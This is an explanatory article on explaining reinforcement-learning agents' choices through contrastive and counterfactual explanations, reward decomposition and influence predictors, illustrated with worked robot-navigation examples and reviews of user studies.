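# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent's choices by the sources of its reward: influence predictors and counterfactual explanations

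## What does "why this action and not that one?" ask of a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Its uses include robots, game-playing programs and self-driving cars. Training gives the agent a rule for choosing actions but no reasons for its choices, so a person who sees a trained robot take an odd turn has no direct way to find out why. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to supply those reasons.

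In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) propose explaining an agent's choices with influence predictors, extra models that learn alongside the agent and each track one source of its reward. In their opening example, a robot has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The upper route looks shorter to the person watching, but the robot takes the lower one because the upper route runs close to a flight of stairs. The person asks why it did not go up.

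### States, rewards and Q-values

The robot's state at a given moment is which square of the floor it occupies and what stands around it. In each state it can choose among a few actions, such as a step up or down. The action leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance, and yields a number called the reward, which is positive for events the designer wants and negative for events the designer wants to prevent. In most tasks, most steps yield a reward of zero. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over the whole trajectory, including reward that arrives many steps after the action that made it possible.

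Later reward counts for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the very next step counts as 10, a step later as 9, and a step after that as 8.1, so that of two otherwise equal routes the shorter one is worth more. The Q-value of an action is the discounted future reward to expect after taking that action in a given state and following the policy from then on:

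Q(s, a) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the state, a the action, r₁ the reward that the action itself brings, r₂ the reward one step later, and so on.

Some made-up figures for the stairs robot illustrate the sum. The robot receives +10 for reaching the goal and −4 for a step past the stairs. If it goes up, it passes the stairs immediately and reaches the goal on its third step. If it goes down, it meets no danger and reaches the goal on its fifth step.

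| First action | Rewards, step by step | Q-value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | −4, 0, +10 | −4 + 0.81 × 10 = 4.1 |
| Down | 0, 0, 0, 0, +10 | 0.656 × 10 = 6.56 |

Down wins, and the robot takes the long way round.

Beyond toy problems, there are too many states for a table of Q-values, so a neural network has to estimate them. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes in a state and outputs an estimated Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. An actor-critic agent trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has an actor, which gives each action a probability, and a critic, which estimates the future reward to expect from the current state. PPO keeps each training update from changing the policy too much at once. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that the critic gets its name because its value estimate is a critique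 of how good the policy is at that state.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained actor-critic agents, which choose each move using the actor's probabilities rather than by comparing Q-values. A comparison of Q-values is still a fair description of what training pushes the actor towards, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues use that description.

### A true answer that does not help

Alabdulkarim and colleagues agree that "Down has the higher Q-value" correctly answers the person's question, but they object that a user cannot easily act on it.

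An ordinary Q-value adds rewards from different sources into a single total, so it doesn't show where the value came from. In the example, the 4.1 for going up is 8.1 from the goal minus 4 for the stairs. For a robot nine steps from the same goal in a building without stairs, the Q-value for setting out is 4.3. The two numbers are nearly the same, although the first reflects danger and the second only distance, and a person would want to respond to these quite differently. The agent received separate rewards for the stairs and the goal during training, but the Q-value doesn't keep them separate because the agent only needs to pick the largest total to act.

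### Why P rather than Q

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that "Why did you take action A?" can mean several things. The person asking may want to know which features of the situation led the agent to take that action, or why it didn't take one of the other available actions.

Research on how people explain things to one another supports the second reading. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and one of his main findings was that explanations are contrastive. People ask why P happened rather than Q, where P is the event they saw (the fact) and Q is the event they expected (the foil). They often leave the foil unstated. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because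 she was hot" works well if the foil is leaving the door closed, but fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

The question "Why did the robot go down?" also leaves the foil unstated. The person may have expected the robot to go up, to wait, or to go down a little later. Miller reports the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that taking the foil to be everything other than the fact amounts to asking for all the causes of the fact. For the robot, that would mean listing every reward on every route. With a definite foil, the explanation only has to identify what differs between two cases. Lipton thinks this is generally easier than giving a full explanation, and it can be done even when nobody knows all the causes.

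Miller notes that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that every "why" question implies a foil. They hold that some questions are about a plain fact, typically asked out of curiosity, and that a good answer to them traces an unbroken chain of causes. The disagreement matters little for the stairs robot, because Van Bouwel and Weber also say that contrastive questions typically arise when people observe something unexpected, and a robot turning away from the shorter route is unexpected.

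Miller complains that most computer systems that address contrastive questions give two complete explanations, one for each case, and do not pick out the difference. Quoting Q-values of 4.1 for up and 6.56 for down is an extreme instance, since the only difference it offers is 2.46. Miller also finds that people get less from statistical relationships than from causes, and a Q-value is a statistical quantity, an average over possible futures. An engineer hunting a fault may want the 2.46, but both points count against giving such numbers to a householder.

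Lipton adds that a contrastive question makes sense when the fact and the foil have largely the same history, so that their differences stand out. An agent's choices fit this condition unusually well. Up and down start from the same square at the same moment, so their histories are identical. They differ only in what follows, the stairs on one route and the extra steps on the other, so an answer has to be about those consequences.

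### Another action or another state

"Counterfactual" means contrary to what happened, and this literature applies the word to both actions and states. A counterfactual action is one that the agent could have taken but did not, usually the one the user expected. The explanation keeps the state the same and describes what would have happened if the agent had taken that action. A counterfactual state is an altered situation in which the agent would have chosen a different action. For the stairs robot, going up is the counterfactual action, and the same floor with a closed gate across the stairs might be a counterfactual state.

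COViz, the program in Amitai, Septon and Amir's *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), forces a simulated agent to take one action it would not have taken, lets the policy take over again for a fixed number of steps, and shows the result next to what the agent really does. This closely follows the definition of the Q-value, in which the agent takes an action and then follows its policy, so the viewer sees the start of one of the futures that the Q-value averages over. COViz selects the foil itself, by default the agent's second-best action, on the assumption that this is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. Alabdulkarim and colleagues have the user name the foil, and run both simulated trajectories to the end of the episode.

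Forcing a single move does not always answer the user's question. If the stairs had been two steps up the corridor instead of one, the robot might well have taken the forced step up, then turned round and gone down, because its policy would still favour the long route. The user would then learn nothing about the short route. Alabdulkarim and colleagues address this by letting the user prescribe a sequence of actions or the complete path.

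*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) defines a counterfactual, in the other sense of the word, as a state that differs minimally from the real one and in which the policy picks another action. Its example from the video game Space Invaders pairs a screen in which the agent moves right with a slightly altered one in which it shoots. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) adds that the altered picture should change only the features that matter to the decision. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a counterfactual can also vary the agent's goal, an event it encountered or an expectation it faced.

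The term "counterfactual" is used loosely enough to mislead. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning as those that generate a similar state with a different action, which leaves out COViz and Experiential Explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternative actions that would have led to better outcomes, which is closer to advice than to explanation. Miller avoids this confusion by using "counterfactual" only for the case in which a cause is absent and "foil" for the outcome that someone expected instead. In his terms, going up would be the foil and the gated stairs would be the counterfactual.

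An answer in either sense explains one decision in one state, which researchers call a local explanation. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, for instance by showing the agent's behaviour in a well-chosen set of states or by fitting a decision tree that approximates the policy. One can easily draw a global conclusion from a local explanation without noticing. Alabdulkarim and colleagues, for example, expect the user to conclude from one answer about a single corridor corner that the agent prefers to avoid stairs. This conclusion concerns the whole policy, and a single comparison supports it only to the extent that the robot treats other stairs in the same way. Amitai and colleagues move from local to global more deliberately, by collecting many pairs of trajectories and building a summary from the pairs whose end points differ most in value.

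### What a user can do with an answer

Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people seek explanations to form a stable model of someone or something, which they can use for prediction and control. A person with a robot in the house and no access to its code cannot retrain it or alter its rewards, but she can gain some control by altering the house. If she learns that the stairs are the reason for the detour, she can block them. Alabdulkarim and colleagues give this example to show how a non-expert can influence an agent without changing it. In the figures used above, a gate that removes the penalty of 4 raises the Q-value of going up from 4.1 to 8.1, above the 6.56 for going down.

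The arithmetic shows which action would now be best, but the robot may not take it. A trained policy is a fixed rule, so a robot that has only met open stairs may keep avoiding them when the gate is shut. The robot must also be able to perceive the gate from where it decides. Still, the user now knows which part of the building to experiment with, which she could not have learned from "down has the higher Q-value".

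Gyevnar and Towers call this property actionability and define it as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. They want researchers to measure it by what people do, for example by whether they can predict an agent's next action, and not only by how satisfied they say they are. They also stress that actionability depends on the audience. An explanation designed for a researcher debugging an agent may not help an end user judge how far to trust that agent. The definition has a gap, however, because a misleading explanation can also change behaviour.

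### Faithful and useful

The missing requirement is faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation matches what actually produces the agent's behaviour. The standard discussion is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the program's real reasoning.

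Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that helping people is no evidence of faithfulness. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights the words in a text that a model supposedly based its answer on. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their own performance improves, even though the system chooses the highlights without regard to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that this case is extreme, but a weaker version requires only that explanations tend to look better when the model is right.

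In rationale generation, a method that Alabdulkarim and colleagues discuss, a model learns from human explanations to produce what a person might say in the agent's place. These rationales are not guaranteed to be faithful, but studies have found that people can still draw actionable insights from them. The explanation "Down has the higher Q-value" is faithful, at least for an agent that chooses by Q-value, but of little use to the person in the corridor.

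Faithfulness is harder to test than usefulness because people cannot judge it. As Jacovi and Goldberg remark, if people already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Researchers use indirect measures instead, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that validating them remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, rather than seeking a yes-or-no answer, since any explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere. An explanation of the robot's behavior might be accurate beside the stairs and poor in a distant room that the robot seldom entered during training.

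The person in the corridor may not notice for a long time that a useful explanation is unfaithful. Suppose she is told that the robot goes down because the carpet on the upper route would slow it. She will predict its turn at that corner correctly every day, and may discover that the explanation is wrong only when she rolls up the carpet and the robot still goes down.

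## How can an agent's expected reward be split by source?

Reward decomposition splits an agent's Q-value for any action in any state into one part for each reward source, much as the stairs robot's 4.1 for going up split into 8.1 and −4. Influence predictors build on this older method, which began as a way to combine simpler agents into one. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave each subagent its own reward function and had a central arbitrator choose the action with the highest sum of the subagents' Q-values. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) used the parts to explain an agent's choices.

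### Why the parts add up

Suppose that the reward at each step is a sum of two terms, g for the goal and h for the stairs, so that r₁ = g₁ + h₁ and so on. Substituting this into the definition of the Q-value gives:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of (g₁ + h₁) + γ(g₂ + h₂) + γ²(g₃ + h₃) + …

= the expected value of (g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃ + …) + the expected value of (h₁ + γh₂ + γ²h₃ + …)

= Q_goal(s, a) + Q_stairs(s, a)

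The second line holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This is true even when the two terms depend on each other, as they do if a fall on the stairs rules out reaching the goal. The same steps work for any number of sources. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves a version in which each source also has a weight, and notes that each source's reward can be any function of the state, however complicated, as long as the sources are added together.

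The proof is about one fixed policy. Both averages run over the same futures, the ones that this policy would produce.

In a slightly larger example, the robot stands at a fork between a short route and a long route to a goal worth +1. The short route takes 4 moves and the long route takes 6, and γ is 0.9. All moves are one-way, so the robot's first move determines its route. The first square after the fork on the short route is beside some stairs, and falling down them gives −1 and ends the run. If the robot never slips, the short route is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the long route 0.9⁵ = 0.590, so the robot takes the short route. The stairs contribute nothing to either value, even though the short route passes beside them.

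Now suppose the robot slips onto the stairs with probability 0.2 on the second move of the short route. It then reaches the goal on only 80% of its attempts, which lowers the goal part to 0.8 × 0.729 = 0.583. The stairs part is 0.2 × 0.9 × (−1) = −0.180.

| Case | Route | Goal part | Stairs part | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slipping | Short | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| No slipping | Long | 0.590 | 0 | 0.590 |
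| Slip probability 0.2 | Short | 0.583 | −0.180 | 0.403 |
| Slip probability 0.2 | Long | 0.590 | 0 | 0.590 |

The robot now goes long. The long route is ahead by 0.187, and the stairs account for 0.180 of that.

The 0.180 understates the effect of a possible fall because it counts only the penalty. A fall also removes the robot's chance of reaching the goal, and the decomposition counts that loss (0.729 − 0.583 = 0.146) under the goal. If an engineer removed the penalty but left the slippery square, the robot would still take the long route, by 0.590 to 0.583. If someone fenced off the stairs so that the robot could not fall, the short route would be worth 0.729 again, well above the long route's 0.590. The parts show which rewards the agent expects to gain or lose, but not which object in the building is responsible.

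### Reward differences and minimal sufficient explanations

Juozapaitis and colleagues explain a preference for action a₁ over action a₂ by subtracting part from part. Their reward difference explanation (RDX) has one entry for each source c:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive entry is a reason for choosing a₁, and a negative entry is a reason against it. A bar chart can show all the entries. For the robot at the slippery fork, the entries for choosing the long route over the short one are +0.007 for the goal and +0.180 for the stairs. These entries show the user the difference between the two choices, as Miller wanted.

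Two bars are easy to read, but the reward function for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten types. To shorten such lists, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the reasons needed to settle the comparison. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a delivery robot prefers the lift to the ramp for these reasons:

| For the lift | Δ | Against the lift | Δ |
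|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering on time | +5 | Bumping into people | −4 |
| Saving battery | +3 | Blocking doors | −1.5 |
| Protecting the parcel | +1 | Wearing out the floor | −0.5 |
| Avoiding noise | +0.5 | | |

The reasons against the lift add up to 6. The positive half of the MSX is the smallest set of reasons in favour whose sum exceeds that total. Delivering on time contributes only 5, but adding saving battery brings the sum to 8, so the set contains those two. The negative half shows why both are needed. Without saving battery, the smaller of the two, the positive set adds up to only 5, and the smallest set of drawbacks that exceeds 5 is bumping into people and blocking doors, at 5.5. The full explanation therefore contains four of the seven reasons, two in favour of the lift and two against it.

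At the slippery fork, both entries favour the long route. Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both halves of the MSX are empty in such a case, from which the user can conclude that the chosen action is better in every respect. Taken literally, their formula would return the stairs, because an empty set sums to 0 and the sum has to exceed 0. The full RDX is better here, because an empty explanation is little help to someone who wants to know about the stairs.

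With a slip probability of 0.1, the goal part favors the short route and the stairs part favors the long one. The short route's goal part is 0.656 and its stairs part is −0.090, for a total of 0.566. The robot still takes the long route, which totals 0.590, but it now gives up 0.066 of goal value to avoid an expected loss of 0.090 on the stairs.

### Which policy the parts describe

During training, an agent does not wait for a whole trajectory to end before it revises its estimates. After each step, the learning rule moves the estimate for source c towards

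r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward just received from that source, s′ is the new state and a′ is an action in that state. The choice of a′ determines which policy the parts describe.

One option is to calculate each part as if the agent will take the actions that are best for that part alone from the next step on. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an architecture, designed to speed up training, whose parts learn this way. At the fork with a slip probability of 0.1, the short route is best for the goal part, which comes to 0.656, and the long route is best for the stairs part, which comes to 0. Their sum is 0.656, which is more than either route is worth, since the short one is worth 0.566 and the long one 0.590. The sum is too high because it combines the speed of the short route with the safety of the long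 one, and this error also inflates the value of every earlier square that leads to the fork.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to the order of two operations. The correct value comes from adding the parts for each action and then taking the maximum over actions. The hybrid architecture takes the maximum of each part before adding, so its result is never smaller than the correct value, and it is larger whenever no single action maximises every part.

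In the simplest example from Laroche and colleagues, an agent can collect either of two goals, each worth 1, or stay put, and collecting one goal ends the run. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going for either goal scores 1. Staying put scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each part's estimate assumes that its own goal will be collected on the next move. The agent therefore waits forever. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor, and show that adding randomness to the agent's choices does not fix the problem. With two equal goals, the problem disappears only if γ is 0.5 or lower, which would make the agent very short-sighted.

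Juozapaitis and colleagues saw something similar in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold bars, a monster and treasure. Their hybrid agent stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. The decomposed values showed that it avoided the treasure, which would end the episode, because the gold part still included gold bars that it could in principle fetch later. Cliffworld is small enough for exact calculation, so they could also compare each agent's learned parts with the true values for its current policy. The hybrid agent's parts were far off, while those of two other methods ended up with almost no error.

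Van Seijen and colleagues wanted values that a network could learn quickly, and they state that acting on the sum is generally not optimal. Their agent still beat human performance on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In a simpler fruit-collecting task, their best results came from computing every part for an agent that moves at random. Those parts add up exactly to the expected reward of moving at random, because they all evaluate that one fixed policy. Laroche and colleagues found that an agent acting on them is too timid near hazards, since an agent moving at random often stumbles into them.

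Russell and Zimdars had already identified a better choice of a′ in 2003, namely the action the agent actually takes next. If each subagent learns with Sarsa, which uses this choice, the combined agent reaches a globally optimal policy, whereas separate Q-learning in each subagent leads to suboptimal behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that Sarsa has a drawback for explanation, because its values include the consequences of random actions that the agent takes to explore while learning but usually no longer takes once trained.

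Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, found this effect in an agent for a small strategy game. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit when it had an alternative, yet the parts of its expected reward for damage to friendly units were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies. They traced this "paranoia" to Sarsa. Of the 124 participants in their test of reward bars and saliency maps, only eight noticed it, and all eight had seen the bars.

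Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend decomposed Q-learning, which finds the action with the highest total expected reward and uses that same action to update the estimate for each source.

| Learning rule | Next action a′ used in the update | What the parts describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reward architecture | The best action for that part alone | What each source could yield with sole control |
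| Decomposed Sarsa | The action taken in training, random ones included | The exploring agent |
| Decomposed Q-learning | The action with the highest total | The finished agent |

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that decomposed Q-learning converges to the optimal policy when values are stored in a table and the agent has enough experience, and that each part of the value converges to its correct value under that policy. The proof does not cover neural networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

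### How much a source sways a decision

A large part of the expected reward can have no effect on a choice, as when the goal contributes 0.6 whichever action the agent picks. MacGlashan and colleagues based their reward influence metric on this observation. They intended it for agents with continuous actions, such as setting an engine's throttle, where there is no short list of alternatives whose expected rewards can be subtracted from one another. The metric is different from the influence values that Alabdulkarim and colleagues' predictors produce.

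Their ideal definition asks how far the best action would move if the designer removed one source of reward and found the best policy again. Because retraining for every source would be expensive, they approximate it with slopes. The gradient of the Q-value, ∇Q, shows in which direction and how steeply the value rises as the action changes a little. The metric compares the gradient of the full Q-value with the gradient of Q₋ᵢ, the Q-value without source i:

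influence of source i = λ × the length of (∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ)

Here λ is a step size between 0 and 1. Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by the part for source i, so the expression in brackets is the gradient of that part multiplied by its weight. Influence therefore rises with the steepness of that part, and a large but flat part has almost none. Dividing each source's influence by the total over all sources gives a fraction that designers can plot over time.

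MacGlashan and colleagues split expected reward by source for a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. The reward for moving forward had the most influence on its decisions almost throughout. The penalty for falling had more influence at two points, first when the robot was close to falling into a pit, and later when it got stuck and preferred standing still to falling.

They also used the metric to improve training. Early on, the penalty for falling had so much influence that it seemed to discourage the robot from trying to walk. Gradually raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 1 helped the robot progress further in early training.

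The ideal definition, which tests whether removing a source changes the choice, can disagree with a reward difference. At the fork with a slip probability of 0.2, removing the stairs penalty leaves the long route ahead by 0.007, and removing the goal reward leaves it ahead by 0.180. Neither removal changes the robot's choice, because either source alone is enough to make the long route better. The ideal definition therefore gives neither source any influence, even though the stairs penalty makes up 96% of the reward difference. The reward difference is what a user needs to understand what separates the two routes, but a designer who wants to know the effect of changing the reward needs the removal test. The slope-based version avoids the all-or-nothing result, but it reflects only the effect of small adjustments to the chosen action and might miss a very different action that is nearly as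 good.

### What decomposition demands of the design

Splitting an agent's expected reward by source requires a reward that is a sum of components, and the agent must receive each component separately during training. Many simulated environments already compute their reward this way but report only the total. A single reward for winning can't be split. The components should also mean something to the person reading the explanation. In Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a small spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that "shaping" rewards, small hints that designers add to speed up learning, governed almost every decision, while the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. That finding is useful to an engineer, but a passenger would need it explained in more familiar terms.

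MacGlashan and colleagues also change the network, giving it one Q-value output per reward source. They train each output on its own reward and add the outputs before improving the policy. A direct implementation in soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous actions, performed clearly worse than the ordinary version across eight environments. It slightly outperformed the ordinary version after they changed how it corrects overestimates and how it handles conflicts between the sources during training.

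Splitting expected reward by source lets designers check each source's estimated value against common sense. A source that only gives penalties cannot have a positive value, yet Juozapaitis et al. and MacGlashan et al. both found positive estimates for such sources in Lunar Lander. An error like this could easily go unnoticed in the total.

The influence metric also needs a model of Q-values, which agents trained with PPO usually lack because their critic estimates only state values. Decomposition can still work with PPO. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a robot-training system with a separate value estimate for each reward component. A language model helps adjust each component's weight during training.

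*Strategy Masking* (2025) splits a trained agent's expected reward by type of behaviour and hides some of the parts when the agent makes a decision, so that a user can switch off an incentive the agent has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues' work suggests caution, because the parts are forecasts for the policy the agent had in training. Changing their weights does not show what would happen under a policy optimised for the new weights.

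### Do people understand an agent better when they see the parts?

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested this online in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. After screening, they had 127 participants for Highway, a driving simulation, and 159 for Pacman. They trained agents with different priorities. One Highway agent, named Fast and Furious, received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent.

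The study showed some participants moments that a program called HIGHLIGHTS had selected because the agent's choice mattered most there, and showed others randomly sampled moments. Within each group, some participants watched short videos, while others saw still images with bars showing the decomposed Q-values.

The bars helped in both environments. Participants who had them identified significantly more preferences than those who watched either kind of video (p between 0.014 and 0.018 in Highway, and below 0.001 in Pacman). Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS improved on random moments only in Pacman (p = 0.002). Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant overall difference, though it may have helped with agents whose priorities were close together, as these average success rates suggest:

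| Agent | Random moments, video | HIGHLIGHTS, video | Random moments, bars | HIGHLIGHTS, bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Furious (Highway) | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Blue Ghost agent (Pacman) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The gain from the bars hardly showed in participants' ratings of confidence and satisfaction. In Highway, these ratings did not differ between conditions, and in Pacman, participants were about as satisfied with HIGHLIGHTS videos as with bars.

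Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars very well. Participants had to rank an agent's reward sources, and the bars show the size of each source's contribution. The task matched the bars even more closely in Pacman, because the researchers had based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values. The Pacman bars also covered only the action the agent chose, so participants could not compare it with an alternative. The results are good evidence that lay people can read a decomposed value, but weaker evidence that they can use one to understand why an agent chose one action over another.

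Septon and colleagues write that the bars reflect the agent's true decision-making, and the bars did show the numbers whose sum determined the agent's choice. But because their agents used the hybrid reward architecture and updated each part separately, the bars could be wrong as forecasts of what the agent would go on to collect, in the same way as the gold bars in Cliffworld. The instructions had nevertheless told Pacman participants that the agent was predicting its future score.

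## What does an influence predictor learn?

Reward decomposition requires an agent with a separate value output for each reward source. Alabdulkarim and colleagues don't divide the agent this way, and instead train their influence predictors on its behavior.

### The training loop

The designer starts by listing the reward sources. For each one, the program creates a neural network with random weights and sets up an empty buffer, a fixed-size store for past experience. The agent then trains as it would without them. Each step produces a transition, which is a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

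After an episode, the program copies every transition once for each source. If the transition's reward came from that source, the copy gets the absolute value of the reward. If it came from another source, the copy gets a reward of 0. Each copy goes into the buffer for its source. The program then samples from each buffer to train the matching network. The agent itself learns from the original transitions and rewards.

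For the robot at the fork, a few steps from two attempts would look like this:

| Step | Agent's reward | Goal predictor's copy | Stairs predictor's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the fork by the short route | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps onto the stairs, ending the attempt | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves the fork by the long route | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the goal | +1 | 1 | 0 |

The rows of zeros are useful too, because they teach the stairs predictor which squares lead to the stairs and which do not.

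The copies keep one predictor's changes to the reward from affecting the other predictors or the agent. In the pseudocode of an earlier version of the paper, Alabdulkarim and colleagues write the new reward over the agent's own record. If that pseudocode were implemented literally, the goal predictor's update would erase the penalty for a fall before the stairs predictor could learn from it, and the agent would then train on the altered record. The journal version copies the transition before changing the reward.

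Unlike the subagents of Russell and Zimdars, an influence predictor does not affect the agent's choice of action during or after training. A bad influence predictor therefore cannot leave the agent stuck in front of a wall, as the hybrid reward architecture did in Cliffworld. But it also cannot send the agent to the places where the predictor has the least data. If the robot never fell down the stairs in training, the stairs predictor's buffer would hold only zeros, and the influence of the stairs would be zero even on the top step.

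### The update rule

The networks learn from a modified version of the ordinary Q-learning rule:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

U_c(s, a) is the influence value of source c for taking action a in state s. |r_c| is the size of the reward that source c gives on this step, and is usually zero. The max is the highest influence value for source c among the actions a′ in the new state s′, and γ discounts it by one step, as in a Q-value.

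Training moves the network's estimate towards the right-hand side, which is the target. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) describes how a deep Q-network adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its current estimate and the target. It computes the target with an older copy of the network, which it updates from time to time.

Influence values spread backwards from the event that gives the reward, and each step of distance multiplies them by γ.

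### An imagined agent that wants to fall

For the goal, the rule gives the value each action would have for an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal. For the stairs, dropping the minus sign turns the penalty into a reward, so the max picks the action that leads to the stairs fastest. The stairs influence is therefore the value each action would have for a hypothetical agent trying to fall down the stairs.

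Alabdulkarim and colleagues write that the predictor learns "the utility of attaining the reward, even if it is negative". They also describe influence predictors as showing how strongly each reward source affects the states that the agent expects to pass through. These quantities differ because the first depends on what the agent could do and the second on what it will do.

If every move succeeds, and the event gives a reward of size 1 and ends the episode, the highest influence value in a state is γ^(d−1), where d is the smallest number of moves needed to cause the event. The predictor has in effect learned how far each state is from the event. The paper's heatmaps fit this description, since the negative influence grows stronger towards the blue squares that carry the penalty.

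The fork shows what follows from this. Suppose the stairs predictor uses the agent's own γ of 0.9, and that on the square beside the stairs the robot can either carry on or step onto them. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' aggregated explanations take the highest influence value in each state and average these values along the path. For the stairs, that gives:

| Route | At the fork | Beside the stairs | Each later square | Average |
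|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (4 squares) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Long (6 squares) | 0.9 | no such square | 0 | 0.15 |

The long route's 0.15 comes entirely from the fork, where the imagined agent could still turn towards the stairs.

These figures are identical whether the floor is dry and the robot never slips, or slippery and the robot slips onto the stairs with probability 0.2 when it tries to carry on. An agent whose goal is to fall doesn't need to slip, because it can step onto the stairs. But the stairs affect the real robot's choice only on the slippery floor, where they account for −0.180 of the short route's Q-value.

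Only the goal predictor's output reflects the danger of falling. Slipping lowers the average goal influence from 0.860 to 0.785 on the short route and from 0.804 to 0.781 on the long one, because even an agent that pursues only the goal cannot prevent slipping.

### What the minus sign was doing

Because the program takes the absolute value inside a rule that contains a max, removing the sign changes which future the estimate describes. Removing the sign from the finished estimate would only change the presentation, making all influences positive so that people can compare them.

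If the minus sign were kept, the max would pick the action that best avoids the stairs. On the dry floor, the value for the stairs would then be −1 for the step onto them and 0 for everything else. On the slippery floor, the value for setting out on the short route would be −0.180, the same as in the decomposition. The hybrid reward architecture would treat the stairs this way, so the signed rule still doesn't account for what the goal might lead the agent to do.

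Laroche and colleagues call both kinds of estimate egocentric, because each learner values an action as if it would also choose all the later ones. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the same flaw in agents built from subtasks an "illusion of control", and finds that computing each subtask's value with the policy that actually picks the actions is enough to fix it. Laroche and colleagues call that approach empathic.

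The same fix would work for influence predictors. The program would replace the highest influence value in the next state with the average influence value of the actions the agent's policy takes there, weighted by their probabilities. At the fork, the stairs influence of taking the short route would then be 0 on the dry floor and 0.18 on the slippery one. The minus sign would also no longer matter, because without a max, dropping it from every penalty would only change −0.18 to 0.18.

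### Accidents during training

There is a good argument for the original rule. An actor-critic agent chooses its actions partly at random while it trains, so it will sometimes choose to step onto the stairs when it stands beside them. This makes the stairs dangerous even if the floor isn't slippery.

The fork shows roughly how much this matters. If the robot steps onto the stairs with probability p whenever it stands beside them, its expected reward is the same as if it slipped with probability p. The short route is then worth 0.729 − 1.629p, which falls below the long route's 0.590 once p exceeds about 0.085. An untrained robot that is equally likely to carry on or step onto the stairs has a p of 0.5, far above that threshold, so the stairs make the long route better for it at this stage.

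This reply is somewhat convincing for the agent that Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds where an agent normally moves in the direction it chooses. They trained it with a small bonus for keeping its choice of action random, which makes such accidents decline more slowly. An agent may also keep avoiding the short route after training because of early accidents. If it abandons the route while it is still clumsy, it gets little further practice there and may not learn that the route has become safe.

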